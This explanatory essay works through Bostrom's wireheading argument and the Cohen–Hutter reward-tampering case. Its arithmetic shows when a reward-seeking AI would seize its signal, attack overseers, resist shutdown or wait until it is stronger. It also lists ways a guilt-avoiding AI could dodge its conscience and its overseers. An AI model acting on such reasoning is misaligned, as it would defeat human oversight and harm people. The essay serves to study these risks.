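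An agent's discounting is time-consistent if the agent never changes its plans merely because time has passed. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this holds exactly when the weights the agent uses at any later time are the weights it used at the start, all multiplied by the same positive number. Multiplying them this way doesn't change which plan is best. If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, only exponential discounting is time-consistent. Weights that depend on the agent's age are also time-consistent, as long as each date keeps the weight it had at the start.

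This applies to the seizure example if γᵏ is replaced with the share of the agent's total discount weight that lies k or more steps ahead. Seizing gives the agent more expected discounted reward than obeying when p times this share is greater than c. Aslanides uses the same share to define an agent's effective horizon, the number of steps after which the share has fallen to some chosen level. With a γ of 0.99, the share falls below 0.8 after 23 steps, so an agent that earns 0.8 by obeying would not openly attempt a seizure that took that long.

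Suppose an agent has weights of 1/(1 + t)², an obedient income of 0.8, and a ten-step attempt that has a 95% chance of success. First let t be the number of steps from the present, which makes this a variant of hyperbolic discounting. Only about 6% of the agent's total weight lies ten or more steps ahead, so starting now would be much worse than never trying. But starting in 111 steps looks better than never trying, because a ten-step delay matters little at that distance, and the agent prefers this starting time to any other. One step later, its preferred starting time is again 111 steps away, so it keeps postponing the attempt and never makes it.

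Now let t be the number of steps since the agent started. The agent begins with the same weights and plan, but its discounting is time-consistent, and it makes the attempt at step 111. The two agents behave identically for the first 110 steps, so an overseer would have to know how each one discounts to tell which was dangerous.

The first agent is not reliably safe either. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that knows it will change its mind may accept a loss to commit itself in advance. An AI that can write software could set a program to start the attempt at step 111, whatever the AI preferred by then.

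Putting things off can also ruin an agent's ordinary work. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can take a single reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 one step later, 3/4 the step after that, and so on. An agent that weighs the present step and the next one equally, and ignores all later steps, always prefers to wait, so it never collects anything. An exponential discounter with a γ of 0.9 waits two steps and takes the 3/4.

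*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tested several forms of discounting in a simulation. The agent knew exactly how its small world worked. At every step it could take a reward of 4, or it could move along a path that gave 1,000 at the sixth step and nothing before. As in the seizure example, the agent had to choose between small immediate rewards and a much larger delayed one, although it had no reward mechanism to seize.

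With exponential discounting and a γ of 0.4 or less, the agent always took the small reward and collected 792 over 200 steps. With a γ of 0.6 or more, it always went for the large one and collected 33,000. At 0.5 it switched erratically between the two, probably because its planning method was only approximate. At every γ, each action matched the plan from one step before, which was how the researchers measured consistency.

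With hyperbolic discounting and a κ of 1.8, the agent planned at each of the 200 steps to take the small reward once more and then set off for the large one, and it never set off. At every other value of κ that Lamont and colleagues tried, the agent stuck to its plans. However, they report that it was short-sighted at low values of κ and far-sighted at high ones, the reverse of what Lattimore and Hutter's formula implies. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can procrastinate for ever, but a designer shouldn't use it to choose a value of κ.

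Another experiment used power discounting, in which the weight of a reward depends on the agent's age and the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. For about 100 steps the agent took only the small reward. It then began to take the large one occasionally, and eventually took only that, although neither its goal nor its world had changed. A reward-seeking AI that discounted like this could turn down an opportunity to seize its reward signal when it was young and take the same opportunity later.

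### What "time" and "maximal" leave open

Bostrom's goal doesn't specify whether the agent discounts per step or per second. Tallec and colleagues show that if engineers shorten the steps and leave γ the same, the agent looks the same number of steps ahead, but those steps cover less time. An agent that acts once a second with a γ of 0.99 looks about 100 seconds ahead. If it acts ten times a second, it looks only about ten seconds ahead.

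Suppose the agent has to move a robot arm to seize the signal, which takes ten seconds. If the agent takes one step a second, the attempt takes ten steps and is worthwhile only if its chance of success is at least 0.885. If faster hardware lets the agent take ten steps a second, the attempt takes 100 steps and is never worthwhile, so the agent is safer.

The opposite happens if the agent discounts per second and the attempt takes ten steps of computation. On the faster hardware, those steps take one second instead of ten, and the chance of success the agent needs falls from 0.885 to 0.808.

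Tallec and colleagues' remedy is to raise γ to the power of the step length, so that the agent looks equally far ahead in seconds whatever the length of its steps. Bostrom's integral suggests discounting by time in this way, rather than by step. However, De Asis and Sutton (2024) point out in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* that naively applying a step-based algorithm to continuous time still leaves a mismatch between the discrete-time and continuous-time returns. They propose a simple change that brings the two closer.

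The choice also affects how much the agent loses from a pause. An agent that discounts per second loses almost everything it values if engineers stop it for a year, whereas one that discounts per step loses nothing, provided it is sure they will start it again.

Bostrom's AI holds its reward signal at "maximal strength", and whether seizing the signal is worthwhile depends partly on how high that maximum is. The worked example sets it at 1, just above the 0.8 that the agent can earn honestly. If the maximum were M, seizing the signal would be worthwhile when p × γᵏ × M > c. With a γ of 0.9, a ten-step attempt is never worthwhile when M is 1, but when M is 10 it is worthwhile at any chance of success above 23%. In Aslanides's maze M was about 10¹⁶, and an agent with a maximum that high would try to seize the signal even if it were very unlikely to succeed.

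Discounted reward may have no maximum. If the agent could keep adding memory to store a larger number, and the number doubled at every step, its discounted value would grow without limit even with a γ of 0.9. The agent would then always have a use for more memory.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) caps the reward function. In its example, a paperclip-making agent's reward can never exceed a constant M, such as 5,000. The designer sets M to a high estimate of how many paperclips the agent could make. Tampering can then be worth at most Σ γᵗM, while diverting resources to it still reduces paperclip production. In some cases this is enough to stop the tampering. The cap wouldn't restrain an agent that wanted a large number in its reward register and could remove the cap.

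### How developers discount reward in language models

Developers mostly don't discount the reward they use to train today's language models. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, surveyed how developers apply reinforcement learning to these models and found that nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1. The model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in many set-ups it receives a single reward at the end, such as a score for a correct answer. Each response is a separate episode of finite length, so the total reward stays finite without discounting.

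Discounting would also work badly here. With a γ of 0.99 per token, a correct answer after 1,000 tokens would earn only about 0.00004 of its full reward. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) explains that developers commonly set γ to 1 so that long responses aren't put at a disadvantage to short ones. Some training code does use a γ just below 1, but according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), its purpose is to reduce noise in estimating how much each token contributed, and the final reward still counts in full.

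Some developers do discount, usually because they want the model to finish sooner:

- *GEM* (2025) reports an experiment in which a small language model had to guess a number between 1 and 50, and learned after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. Lower values of γ pushed it towards the fewest turns possible, a little under six on average.
- *IterResearch* (2025) uses a γ of 0.995 per step for an agent that does research. The third step of a successful five-step search earns 0.99, and the third step of a successful twenty-step search earns about 0.918.
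- *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discounts the reward for a correct answer according to how many tokens of reasoning came before it.

In all three cases, the discount trains the model to avoid unnecessary steps within one task, and the model gets no reward after the task ends.

Bostrom's example therefore doesn't literally describe how most language models learn, because their training usually involves neither discounting nor an endless future. But the motive to seize the signal doesn't depend on either. Suppose that a model did have the final goal of getting the reward at the end of its current episode, which its training alone doesn't establish. With a γ of 1, delay doesn't reduce the reward as long as the model finishes before the episode ends. If a failed attempt earns 0, seizing the signal yields more expected reward than honest work whenever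 p > c, where c is now the reward the model expects from honest work. The model needs a better than 90% chance of getting away with tampering on a task it would solve nine times in ten, but only a little over 10% on a task it would solve one time in ten, so the incentive to tamper is strongest on the hardest tasks.

If an episode gives reward at each of N steps, the end of the episode protects the overseers much as discounting does. Seizing the signal yields more reward than obeying when p × (N − k) > c × N. If obeying yields c = 0.8 per step and the attempt takes k = 10 steps, seizing never yields more in an episode of 50 steps, because even certain success would only match the reward from obeying. The agent needs a chance of success of about 0.89 in an episode of 100 steps and about 0.81 in one of 1,000, because a longer task leaves it more time to benefit from a successful attempt.

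The finite episode does remove any direct reason to keep the signal high afterwards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* assumes that training maximises the reward an agent will receive from now until the end of time, and infers that the agent would want to stop humans from turning it off. This assumption fits Bostrom's integral better than it fits the training that Yang and colleagues describe. The inference would hold for a language model only if training on short episodes gave the model a goal that extends beyond them.

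## Work out what the agent does after it controls its reward

Suppose an AI has seized its reward signal and holds it at the maximum. Its designer might hope that it will do no further harm. Heroin addicts often lose interest in their jobs and friends, and an AI whose reward can't go any higher might similarly ignore everything outside its own memory. It would sit idle in its data centre until somebody switched it off.

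Bostrom replies that even an addict takes steps to secure his supply. The AI's final goal also includes future reward, so it needs to stay switched on and in control of the reward signal. Holding the signal at its maximum takes very little effort, which leaves most of the AI's intelligence and equipment free, and it has no other final goal to use them for. Bostrom expects the AI to use them to make the signal last longer, strengthen it if possible, and protect it. The AI could always add another backup system, and if it ran out of ideas for reducing the risk, it could build more computers to look for new ones. The result is infrastructure profusion, in which the AI turns large parts of the reachable universe into equipment for its goal, sacrificing everything else of value.

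In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the interviewer asked Cohen, an AI safety researcher, why an AI wouldn't start by changing a line of its own code, which looks much easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that an AI that only changed its code would expect people to shut it down, perhaps the next day. One day of maximum reward is worth very little to an agent that plans for the long term, so it would have to take over the world as well.

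An AI might still wirehead early if it planned only a short way ahead or didn't know that its overseers would object. Its designers would lose a working system, but they could study what went wrong and build another.

### How much is protection worth?

Let r be the reward per year with the signal at its maximum, and ρ the discount rate. Let λ be the hazard, meaning the yearly rate at which the agent risks losing control of the signal for good. Its chance of still having control after t years is e^(−λt), so the value of its future is

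V = ∫ r e^(−ρt) e^(−λt) dt = r / (ρ + λ)

If the agent could remove the hazard completely, the value would be r/ρ. This is 1 + λ/ρ times the value with the hazard, so removing the hazard would raise the value by the fraction λ/ρ.

Getting rid of the hazard may itself be dangerous. Suppose the agent would have to attack the people who might interfere, and has a probability ε of losing everything in the attempt. Attacking pays when (1 − ε) × r/ρ is greater than r/(ρ + λ), which simplifies to

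ε < λ / (ρ + λ)

The table uses a reward of 1 per year and a hazard of 1%.

| Discount rate | Value with the hazard | Value without it | Gain from removing it | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 100 | 100% | 50% |
| 5% | 16.7 | 20 | 20% | 16.7% |
| 20% | 4.76 | 5 | 5% | 4.8% |
| 100% | 0.99 | 1 | 1% | 0.99% |

At a discount rate of 100%, a reward one year away counts for only 37% as much as the same reward now, yet removing the hazard still gains the agent 1%. The gain shrinks as the discount rate rises but never reaches zero. Any positive gain is enough for Bostrom's argument, because an agent with a spare power station and no other use for it will accept even a tiny one.

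The gain also shrinks as the agent becomes safer. Suppose the discount rate is 5% and each doubling of the resources the agent uses for protection halves the hazard. The first doubling adds about 1.5 to the value of the agent's future, the second about 0.87 and the eleventh about 0.002. Cohen says such an agent would still act to raise its chance of maximum reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. People feel that using energy for so small a gain is a waste, but he says it's unclear how to build that feeling into an agent.

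The last column of the table supports Bostrom's argument less well. An agent with a discount rate of 100% would leave people alone unless it was more than 99% sure of winning. Overseers could also lower the hazard by leaving the wireheaded agent switched on. With a hazard of 0.1% and a discount rate of 5%, the agent would accept at most about a 2% risk of losing. A wireheaded AI might therefore behave peacefully for a long time. It would stop doing so once it had a decisive strategic advantage, because ε would then be close to zero.

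Some agents would gain nothing from protection. In Aslanides's maze, nothing could take the maximum reward away after the agent reached the special tile, so λ was zero. Bostrom also concedes in a note to chapter 8 that some designs might leave an AI incapacitated and harmless. For example, an AI might overwrite the part of itself that estimates future reward. Every plan would then look equally good to it, including doing nothing while somebody unplugged it. But an AI that could foresee this would have a reason to leave that part alone, so this outcome is more likely for clumsy AIs than for very capable ones.

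### Discounting and expansion into space

Discounting need not make the agent stop expanding, as Bostrom explains in note 18 to his seventh chapter. The speed of light lets the agent's resources grow only polynomially, roughly as a power of time, while exponential discounting shrinks their present value much faster. But the present value of the resources needed to send out another space probe 100 million years from now shrinks by the same discount factor as the present value of what the probe will bring in, apart from a constant.

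That constant can matter a lot. Suppose a probe uses one unit of resources at launch and returns three units ten years later. At a discount rate of 5%, the three units are worth 1.82 at launch, so the probe is worth sending whether it launches tomorrow or in a million years. At a rate of 20%, they are worth only 0.41, so the probe is never worth sending. The launch date cancels out of the comparison, but the delay between using the resources and getting the return still matters. Bostrom keeps this delay short by imagining that the agent makes the probe from resources it acquired shortly before.

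In note 19 he says the expansion would come in spurts, because matter is unevenly spread among planets, stars and galaxies. It would stop because the accelerating expansion of the universe had put everything else out of reach, not because the agent discounts future reward.

### Why reward data can't tell the agent what its designers meant

Bostrom's AI pursues its reward signal because a programmer made that its final goal. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches a similar result for an agent whose designers meant the reward only as information about something else.

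The example starts with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. This assumes away the problem of measuring goodness, so anything that still goes wrong must have another cause. The designers point a camera at the box, and a program reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent isn't told how the world works and has to learn where its reward comes from.

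It can form at least two hypotheses. Under the distal hypothesis, the reward equals the number on the box. Under the proximal hypothesis, it equals the number the camera sees. ("Distal" means further from the agent and "proximal" means nearer.) With invented numbers, its experience might look like this:

| Situation | Box shows | Camera sees | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
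| Another ordinary day | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The agent holds a paper marked "1" in front of the camera | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows fit both hypotheses, as would any number of further ordinary days. The third row refutes the distal hypothesis, but no experiment could refute the proximal one in the same way, because the agent only ever receives the number that reaches it. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent may decide its designers were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and that "no observation can refute that".

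The other interviewer on Hear This Idea suggested that the designers could show the agent the trick with the paper during training and tell it that this doesn't count. Cohen replied that they would need some way to tell it, such as a button that cancels the reward. The agent could then conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. This hypothesis is slightly more complicated than the earlier one, but it is still about the camera. Cohen allows that enough tricks of this kind might make the hypothesis too complicated for the agent to take seriously, and would like people to investigate this.

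The argument needs six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in the interview:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out regarding the distal hypothesis as far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Experiments cost it little.
5. It has such a wide range of possible actions that some course of action would let it take over the world.
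6. If it can win a contest against less capable opponents, it probably will.

The first four lead the agent to test the hypotheses and adopt the proximal one. They depend on one another and on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.8 per step from honest work, an experiment takes ten steps without reward, and the agent could then get 1 per step if the proximal hypothesis were true. With 1,000 steps left and no discounting, the experiment raises expected total reward if the agent gives that hypothesis a probability above about 4%. With a million steps left, the threshold is about 0.004%. A designer who relies on the agent's initial bias towards the distal hypothesis therefore needs a much stronger bias in an agent that plans further ahead.

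Under the last two assumptions, the agent goes from controlling its reward to controlling the world. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) had already described an agent that neutralises every intelligent threat to it, meaning people, and then gives itself maximum reward. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain that the agent would never stop trying to increase the probability that its camera sees a 1 for ever. More energy could always reduce the risk from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans, so the agent would compete with people "for every joule of usable energy on Earth". The University of Oxford's summary, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, adds that people would have no energy left for things like growing food.

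### Which assumptions fail?

Cohen says the third assumption fails for a chess program. "I get reward when I win" is a much simpler hypothesis than "I am on a planet called Earth, where a computer is simulating a chess game and rewards me when it records a win". The program would have no reason to test the second hypothesis, and could hardly do so by making chess moves. He expects the assumption to hold for agents that already need a detailed model of cameras, computers and people to do their work.

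A more basic objection is that training doesn't give an agent the goal of getting reward. The interviewer, who took this objection from two online posts, including Alex Turner's "Reward is not the optimization target", compared training to breeding from whichever dog in a litter does a task best. After many generations, the dogs might be excellent at the task without ever learning that anybody was selecting them.

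In reply, Cohen imagines an agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another. In each game it must learn what counts as success, so it has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. It could then interfere with that observation. Cohen also doubts that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to get reward.

This reply is good for an agent that has to discover its task from feedback while it works, but weaker for one that learns a task in training and then does it without further reward, or that receives its instructions in words. An agent can also form a hypothesis about reward without making reward its goal, just as a person can correctly predict that heroin would feel wonderful and still refuse it. Turner's objection therefore applies to the assumption that trained systems resemble the agent in the magic box, not to the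 logic of the example. Trained systems that don't resemble that agent might still have a reason to control their reward, because further training could change their goals.

The fifth assumption is also open to doubt. The interviewer pointed out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agreed that it's hard. He also doubts that a weaker agent would cause a smaller disaster by the same route, since people would switch it off if it did anything alarming. If he's right, there would be very little trouble before the agent is strong enough to take over.

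Cohen thinks other AIs would fail to protect us if they too were long-term reward maximisers, because the strongest agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. Two equally strong agents could share a system for deflecting comets and leave people out of the arrangement. Cohen's argument doesn't show that AIs with a different goal would accept such an offer.

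The conclusion about energy requires a premise beyond the six assumptions. An agent could take over the world and then find that the last thousandth of Earth's energy made no measurable difference to its camera. To infer that it would take that energy too, Cohen and Hutter need the agent to expect some gain from every extra joule and no loss from taking it. Bostrom uses the same premise, and it is plausible for an agent that has already taken over. Before then, the agent could lose more by fighting over the energy than it would gain from having it.

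The second interviewer asked whether the confusion about reward mattered, since an agent with a good goal might also fear interference. Cohen replied that an agent convinced of the distal hypothesis would, by the design of the example, try to make the world better, although it might seek power to do so. If the reward came from a person typing in how satisfied they were, the person might hate a takeover, which would give the agent a reason not to take over if it cared about the person's satisfaction, but not if it cared about the typed number.

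### Would a limited goal be safer?

If maximising causes the problem, a designer could give the AI a fixed target instead. Bostrom considers an AI whose final goal is to make at least a million paperclips. It might seem that this AI would build one factory, make a million paperclips and stop.

An AI with the goal of making a million paperclips can't be certain that it has succeeded. Suppose its utility is 1 if a million paperclips exist and 0 if they don't, and it is 99.9999% sure that they do. Stopping has an expected utility of 0.999999. If making another batch would raise its confidence to 99.99999%, doing so has an expected utility of 0.9999999, so the AI makes the batch. In a passage that IEET quotes, Bostrom says a sensible AI "would never assign exactly zero probability" to having failed.

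Asking for exactly a million paperclips stops the AI from making spares, but it can keep counting the ones it has, and it could build an enormous computer to check for some obscure mistake. Asking for a range, such as 800,000 to 1.5 million, makes a miscount much less likely to matter but doesn't reduce the probability of failure to zero.

The designer could instead set a confidence threshold, so that the AI has fully achieved its goal once it is 95% likely to have made the paperclips. This is a form of satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough. Bostrom objects that many plans would pass the threshold, and the AI needn't pick one that a person would find natural. Building a factory passes, but so does turning the solar system into a paperclip project. If the first plan the AI considers is to maximise the probability of success, that plan is good enough and the AI has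 no reason to look for another.

The argument about certainty works only if further checking has no downside that the AI cares about. Once the chance of failure is one in a billion, even a tiny penalty for using energy would make stopping the better choice. The designer would then have to examine the penalty too, since the AI might find a way to use energy without recording it. Checking can also reduce the chance of success, for example if people notice the enormous computer and attack the AI.

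The AI's arithmetic also has limited precision. The usual 64-bit number format rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ to 1, so an AI that calculated its chance of success this way would eventually see no benefit in another check. A designer shouldn't rely on this, because the AI might calculate its chance of failure instead, and the same format can store a probability as small as 10⁻³⁰⁰.

The argument about the 95% threshold shows only that a satisficing AI could choose a disastrous plan. How likely it is to do so depends on the order in which it considers plans, and Bostrom gives no reason to think that the disastrous ones usually come first. A planner that started with short plans that use few resources would find the one involving the factory long before the one involving the solar system. He is right that the goal doesn't guarantee this outcome, so the designer also has to examine the search procedure.

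Readers in Grace's group suggested limiting the energy the AI could use, the area it could affect or the number of computing cycles it could spend. One reader, in the discussion under *Superintelligence 12*, defended satisficing on the grounds that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never stopped optimising. This is probably true of any machine that depends on its owner for electricity, but it doesn't apply to one that has taken control of its power supply.

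John Danaher, who wrote the IEET essay, says he doesn't know what to make of this. Bostrom seems to think the risk stays significant however far-fetched the possibilities become, and Danaher finds it hard to say how far-fetched a possibility has to be before we can ignore it. For limited goals, Bostrom's argument is strong if the AI would lose nothing by going on, even when the remaining doubt is absurdly small. If it would lose anything, we have to compare the loss with the gain.

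### The Riemann hypothesis

Bostrom also applies the idea to an AI whose final goal is to find out whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, is true. The AI turns the solar system, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer, into computronium, which is matter arranged to compute as well as possible. According to LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, the example may have come from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research.

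In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described an attempt on the Riemann Hypothesis by Claude, the company's AI model. Claude failed, but it improved a longstanding result on a related problem. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the hypothesis is proved.

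This shows that an AI can help settle the question without taking over the solar system. Bostrom's example should now be less convincing to anyone who accepted it because the problem seemed to need a planet-sized computer. The proof also counts against the simplest version of the story, in which someone asks a capable AI to prove the hypothesis and catastrophe follows.

This case doesn't test Bostrom's own version, because nobody had given Claude the final goal of settling the hypothesis, and Claude had no decisive strategic advantage. It was working with a mathematician, Levent Alpöge, who could change the task or stop. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a *Quanta Magazine* report that Alpöge had guided Claude repeatedly over several months. In his own statement, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*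 (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge gives Claude more of the credit for the final stage. He had chosen the line of attack, but he says Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

The result may matter more for how soon an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can reliably test, including improving AI. If he is right, the power that Bostrom's example requires could arrive sooner. But we still wouldn't know what an AI with that power would do after proving a theorem.

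Checking the proof does resemble one part of Bostrom's argument. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that independently written checkers accepted the full proof. To address the worry that Lean's own logic might contain a flaw, the Lean and Mathlib communities also used two checkers that have been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof.

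Each check reduced the remaining doubt. The communities then declared full confidence and looked forward to mathematicians explaining the new ideas in the proof. An AI that cared only about whether the hypothesis was true would value the explanation only as another way to check the answer. If it could use more computing power without giving anything up, it would have a reason to run the checkers again.

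## Examine the goal of avoiding guilt

Suppose an AI manages flats for a landlord. Its designer has given it a conscience module that produces guilt, or something that functions like guilt, whenever the AI judges that it has wronged a tenant. The AI's final goal is to avoid that guilt. When a boiler breaks down one winter, the designer expects the AI to get it repaired, because leaving tenants in the cold would make it feel guilty.

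This goal refers to a signal, the output of the module, and the signal depends on more than how warm the tenants are. The AI has to find out that they are cold, count this as its own doing, and compare what it did with some standard of how to treat tenants. It could therefore avoid guilt in several ways without touching the boiler:

- It could remove the module, as Bostrom's AI does.
- It could avoid evidence of harm by no longer opening messages from tenants.
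- It could avoid situations that trigger guilt by handing the coldest building to another manager.
- It could weaken its standard by deciding that nobody in an old building is entitled to reliable heating.
- It could lower what the tenants expect by telling them before winter that the heating will probably fail.
- It could cease to exist by deleting its own program.

The tenants are cold in every case. The AI can remove the module only if it can rewrite itself. Ignoring messages, handing over a building, relaxing a standard and sending out a warning are ordinary management decisions, so the AI could do these things long before it had a decisive strategic advantage. They are also harder for an overseer to spot, because each can be innocent. A manager may have good reasons to hand over a building, and tenants are usually better off with an honest warning.

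### Guilt has a floor at zero

The reward-seeking agent did not reach its maximum reward through honest work, but an agent that wants to avoid guilt might reach its best possible outcome, zero guilt, by behaving well. If the AI never did anything wrong and the module that produces its guilt never made a mistake, the AI would gain nothing by removing the module.

But managing flats involves accidents, hard choices and false alarms. Suppose that conscientious work brings the AI an average of 0.01 units of guilt per step, and that its discount factor γ is 0.99. Its discounted total guilt is then 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1. Suppose also that removing the module takes one step and sets off a final burst of guilt, because the module classifies its own removal as wrong. The AI reduces its discounted guilt by removing the module if the burst is smaller than 1. With a γ of 0.999 the threshold rises to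 10, so a more patient AI will accept a larger burst. A designer could make the module produce a larger burst, but would have to test that change like any other.

Threatening to switch off a guilt-avoiding AI doesn't help, although the same threat can restrain a reward-seeker. If overseers switch the AI off for tampering with its conscience, it will never feel guilty again, which is what it wanted. In the example, it would try to remove its conscience however poor its chances, provided that the burst of guilt was small enough and failure led to shutdown. Overseers would do better to threaten to leave the AI running with its conscience intact.

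Once the module has gone, the AI's guilt is at its floor, and it might seem to have nothing left to do. However, its goal covers future guilt too, and somebody might restore the module. Let g be the guilt per year that a restored module would produce, λ the yearly rate at which the AI risks having it restored for good, and ρ the discount rate. The AI's expected discounted guilt is

g × λ / [ρ × (ρ + λ)]

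With g at 1, λ at 1% and ρ at 5%, this is about 3.3. A reward-seeker that receives 1 per year under the same hazard and discount rate would gain the same amount by removing the hazard. The floor at zero therefore doesn't weaken the AI's reason to stop people from interfering. That reason may even be stronger, because g depends on what the AI has done in the meantime. If it has let a hundred tenants freeze, it would feel a lot of guilt once its conscience was restored, unless it had also erased its memory of them.

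The two goals differ most over shutdown, which a reward-seeker has reason to resist. For an AI that only wants to avoid guilt, deleting itself is at least as good as running without a conscience, and safer, as long as nobody restarts it from a backup. A designer could rule this out by changing the goal to running with a clear conscience, but the AI would then have a reason to stay on and lock the output of its conscience module at "not guilty".

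Few designers would build an AI whose only goal was to avoid guilt, because the flats would go unmanaged. A more realistic proposal would give the AI a job, such as collecting as much rent as possible, and use guilt to make it behave decently. Deleting itself would then be a bad option, because it would collect no rent. But removing its conscience would be more attractive than before, because it could then also save money by cutting the heating without feeling guilty.

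### Choosing not to know

People resemble this second kind of AI because guilt is one of several things that motivate them. They can't remove their consciences, but they can often choose what to find out. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) tested whether people use this freedom to behave selfishly.

In the basic version of their experiment, one participant chose between option A, which paid them $6 and an anonymous stranger $1, and option B, which paid them $5 each. Spiekermann (2013) reports in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* that 74% chose B. In the other version, the participant still got $6 from A and $5 from B but didn't know how the choice would affect the stranger. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, A was better for both. The participant could find out for free by clicking a button.

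Of the participants who had this button, 44% didn't click it, and 86% of those took the $6. Only 25% of the people who clicked and learned that A would hurt the stranger still chose A. Someone who cared how much the stranger got had good reason to click, but a completely selfish person had none, so the 44% alone doesn't show that anyone was avoiding guilt. Stronger evidence is that people became less generous when they could avoid learning what the stranger would get.

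Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result with a double-blind design and controls for other explanations. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by Choice*, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this type. They found that 40% of people avoided information they could easily have had, and that altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than in experiments that gave people the information. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Linh Vu reports the drop as 55% to 39%.

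These people may have been avoiding guilt, or they may just not have been paying attention. Vu points out that participants who chose to find out were 7 percentage points more likely to be altruistic than participants whom the experimenters had told. If people had chosen at random whether to click, the two groups should have behaved alike.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of what the ignorant participants would have done if told the facts. About 62% of the 60% who chose to know were altruistic, which is 37% of all participants. If 55% of everyone would have been altruistic when told, the remaining 18% must have been among those who stayed ignorant. This suggests that nearly half of the ignorant participants would have shared if told, assuming that choosing to click doesn't itself change how people behave.

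Inattention probably explains some of the ignorance. In Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, the researchers say they can't rule out that some participants merely failed to click. Ignorance rates ranged from 16% to 73% across the 14 studies covered in Grossman and Hua's *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (2025). In an earlier experiment by Grossman, the rate fell sharply when participants had to say whether they wanted the information, instead of staying ignorant by default, and fell further when they saw it unless they declined. Some other studies, including ones on Norwegian samples, found no such effect.

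On the other hand, the British Psychological Society notes that in some studies 20% to 40% of participants said they would pay to remain ignorant, which is hard to explain as inattention. The safest reading is that a substantial minority of people use ignorance as an excuse, and that small changes to the set-up greatly change how many do. It could therefore matter a great deal whether the landlord's AI sees tenants' complaints automatically or only when it asks for them.

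### Using another door

People can also avoid the situation altogether. For *Avoiding the Ask* (2017), Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman worked with the Salvation Army, a charity whose volunteers ring bells and collect money outside American shops before Christmas. Over four weekdays in December 2009, they placed bell ringers at one or both main entrances of a supermarket near Boston. In some periods the ringers only rang the bell and avoided eye contact. In others they tried to catch each shopper's eye and said, "Hi, how are you? Merry Christmas. Please give today."

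The silent ringers had no discernible effect on which door people used, but many people avoided ringers who asked for money. With a ringer at only one door, the researchers counted 2,563 people passing through it, in or out, while the ringer was silent, and 1,728 while the ringer was asking, which means almost a third of the traffic had gone elsewhere. Even so, the request increased the number of givers by 55% and the amount they gave by 69%.

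Most of the missing shoppers must have used a third door round the corner, marked "recycling". The researchers didn't realise until afterwards that it led into the shop, so they hadn't counted anyone there and had to infer its use from the drop in traffic at the other two doors. They also had only 16 blocks of time to compare. To check that they hadn't just picked quiet periods for the request, they went back in the summer of 2013 and counted shoppers at all three doors with no bell ringers present. Traffic barely varied between the corresponding periods.

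In a later experiment in Anchorage, Alaska, with a different charity, shoppers again avoided a spoken request, though fewer of them did. They avoided it most when the temperature was just above freezing. At 0°F they stopped avoiding it, presumably because a longer walk in the cold seemed worse than feeling a little guilty.

Andreoni and colleagues infer that most of the avoiders in Boston would not have given anything if asked, and walked about 70 extra feet to escape the discomfort of saying no. If so, the charity lost little when these people used another door, and avoiding guilt did hardly any harm. But the experiment didn't measure guilt, and the researchers accept that social pressure could also explain the results. Some shoppers may have felt entitled to keep their money and merely disliked saying no to the person asking.

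### Weakening the standard

Somebody who knows all the facts can still decide that he is obliged to do less. Spiekermann describes an experiment by Konow in which participants worked in pairs, each stuffing ten letters into envelopes. The experimenter credited one with 55 to 75 cents per letter and the other with 25 to 45 cents, and told both that the difference was arbitrary. The better-paid participant then divided their joint earnings and kept 59% on average.

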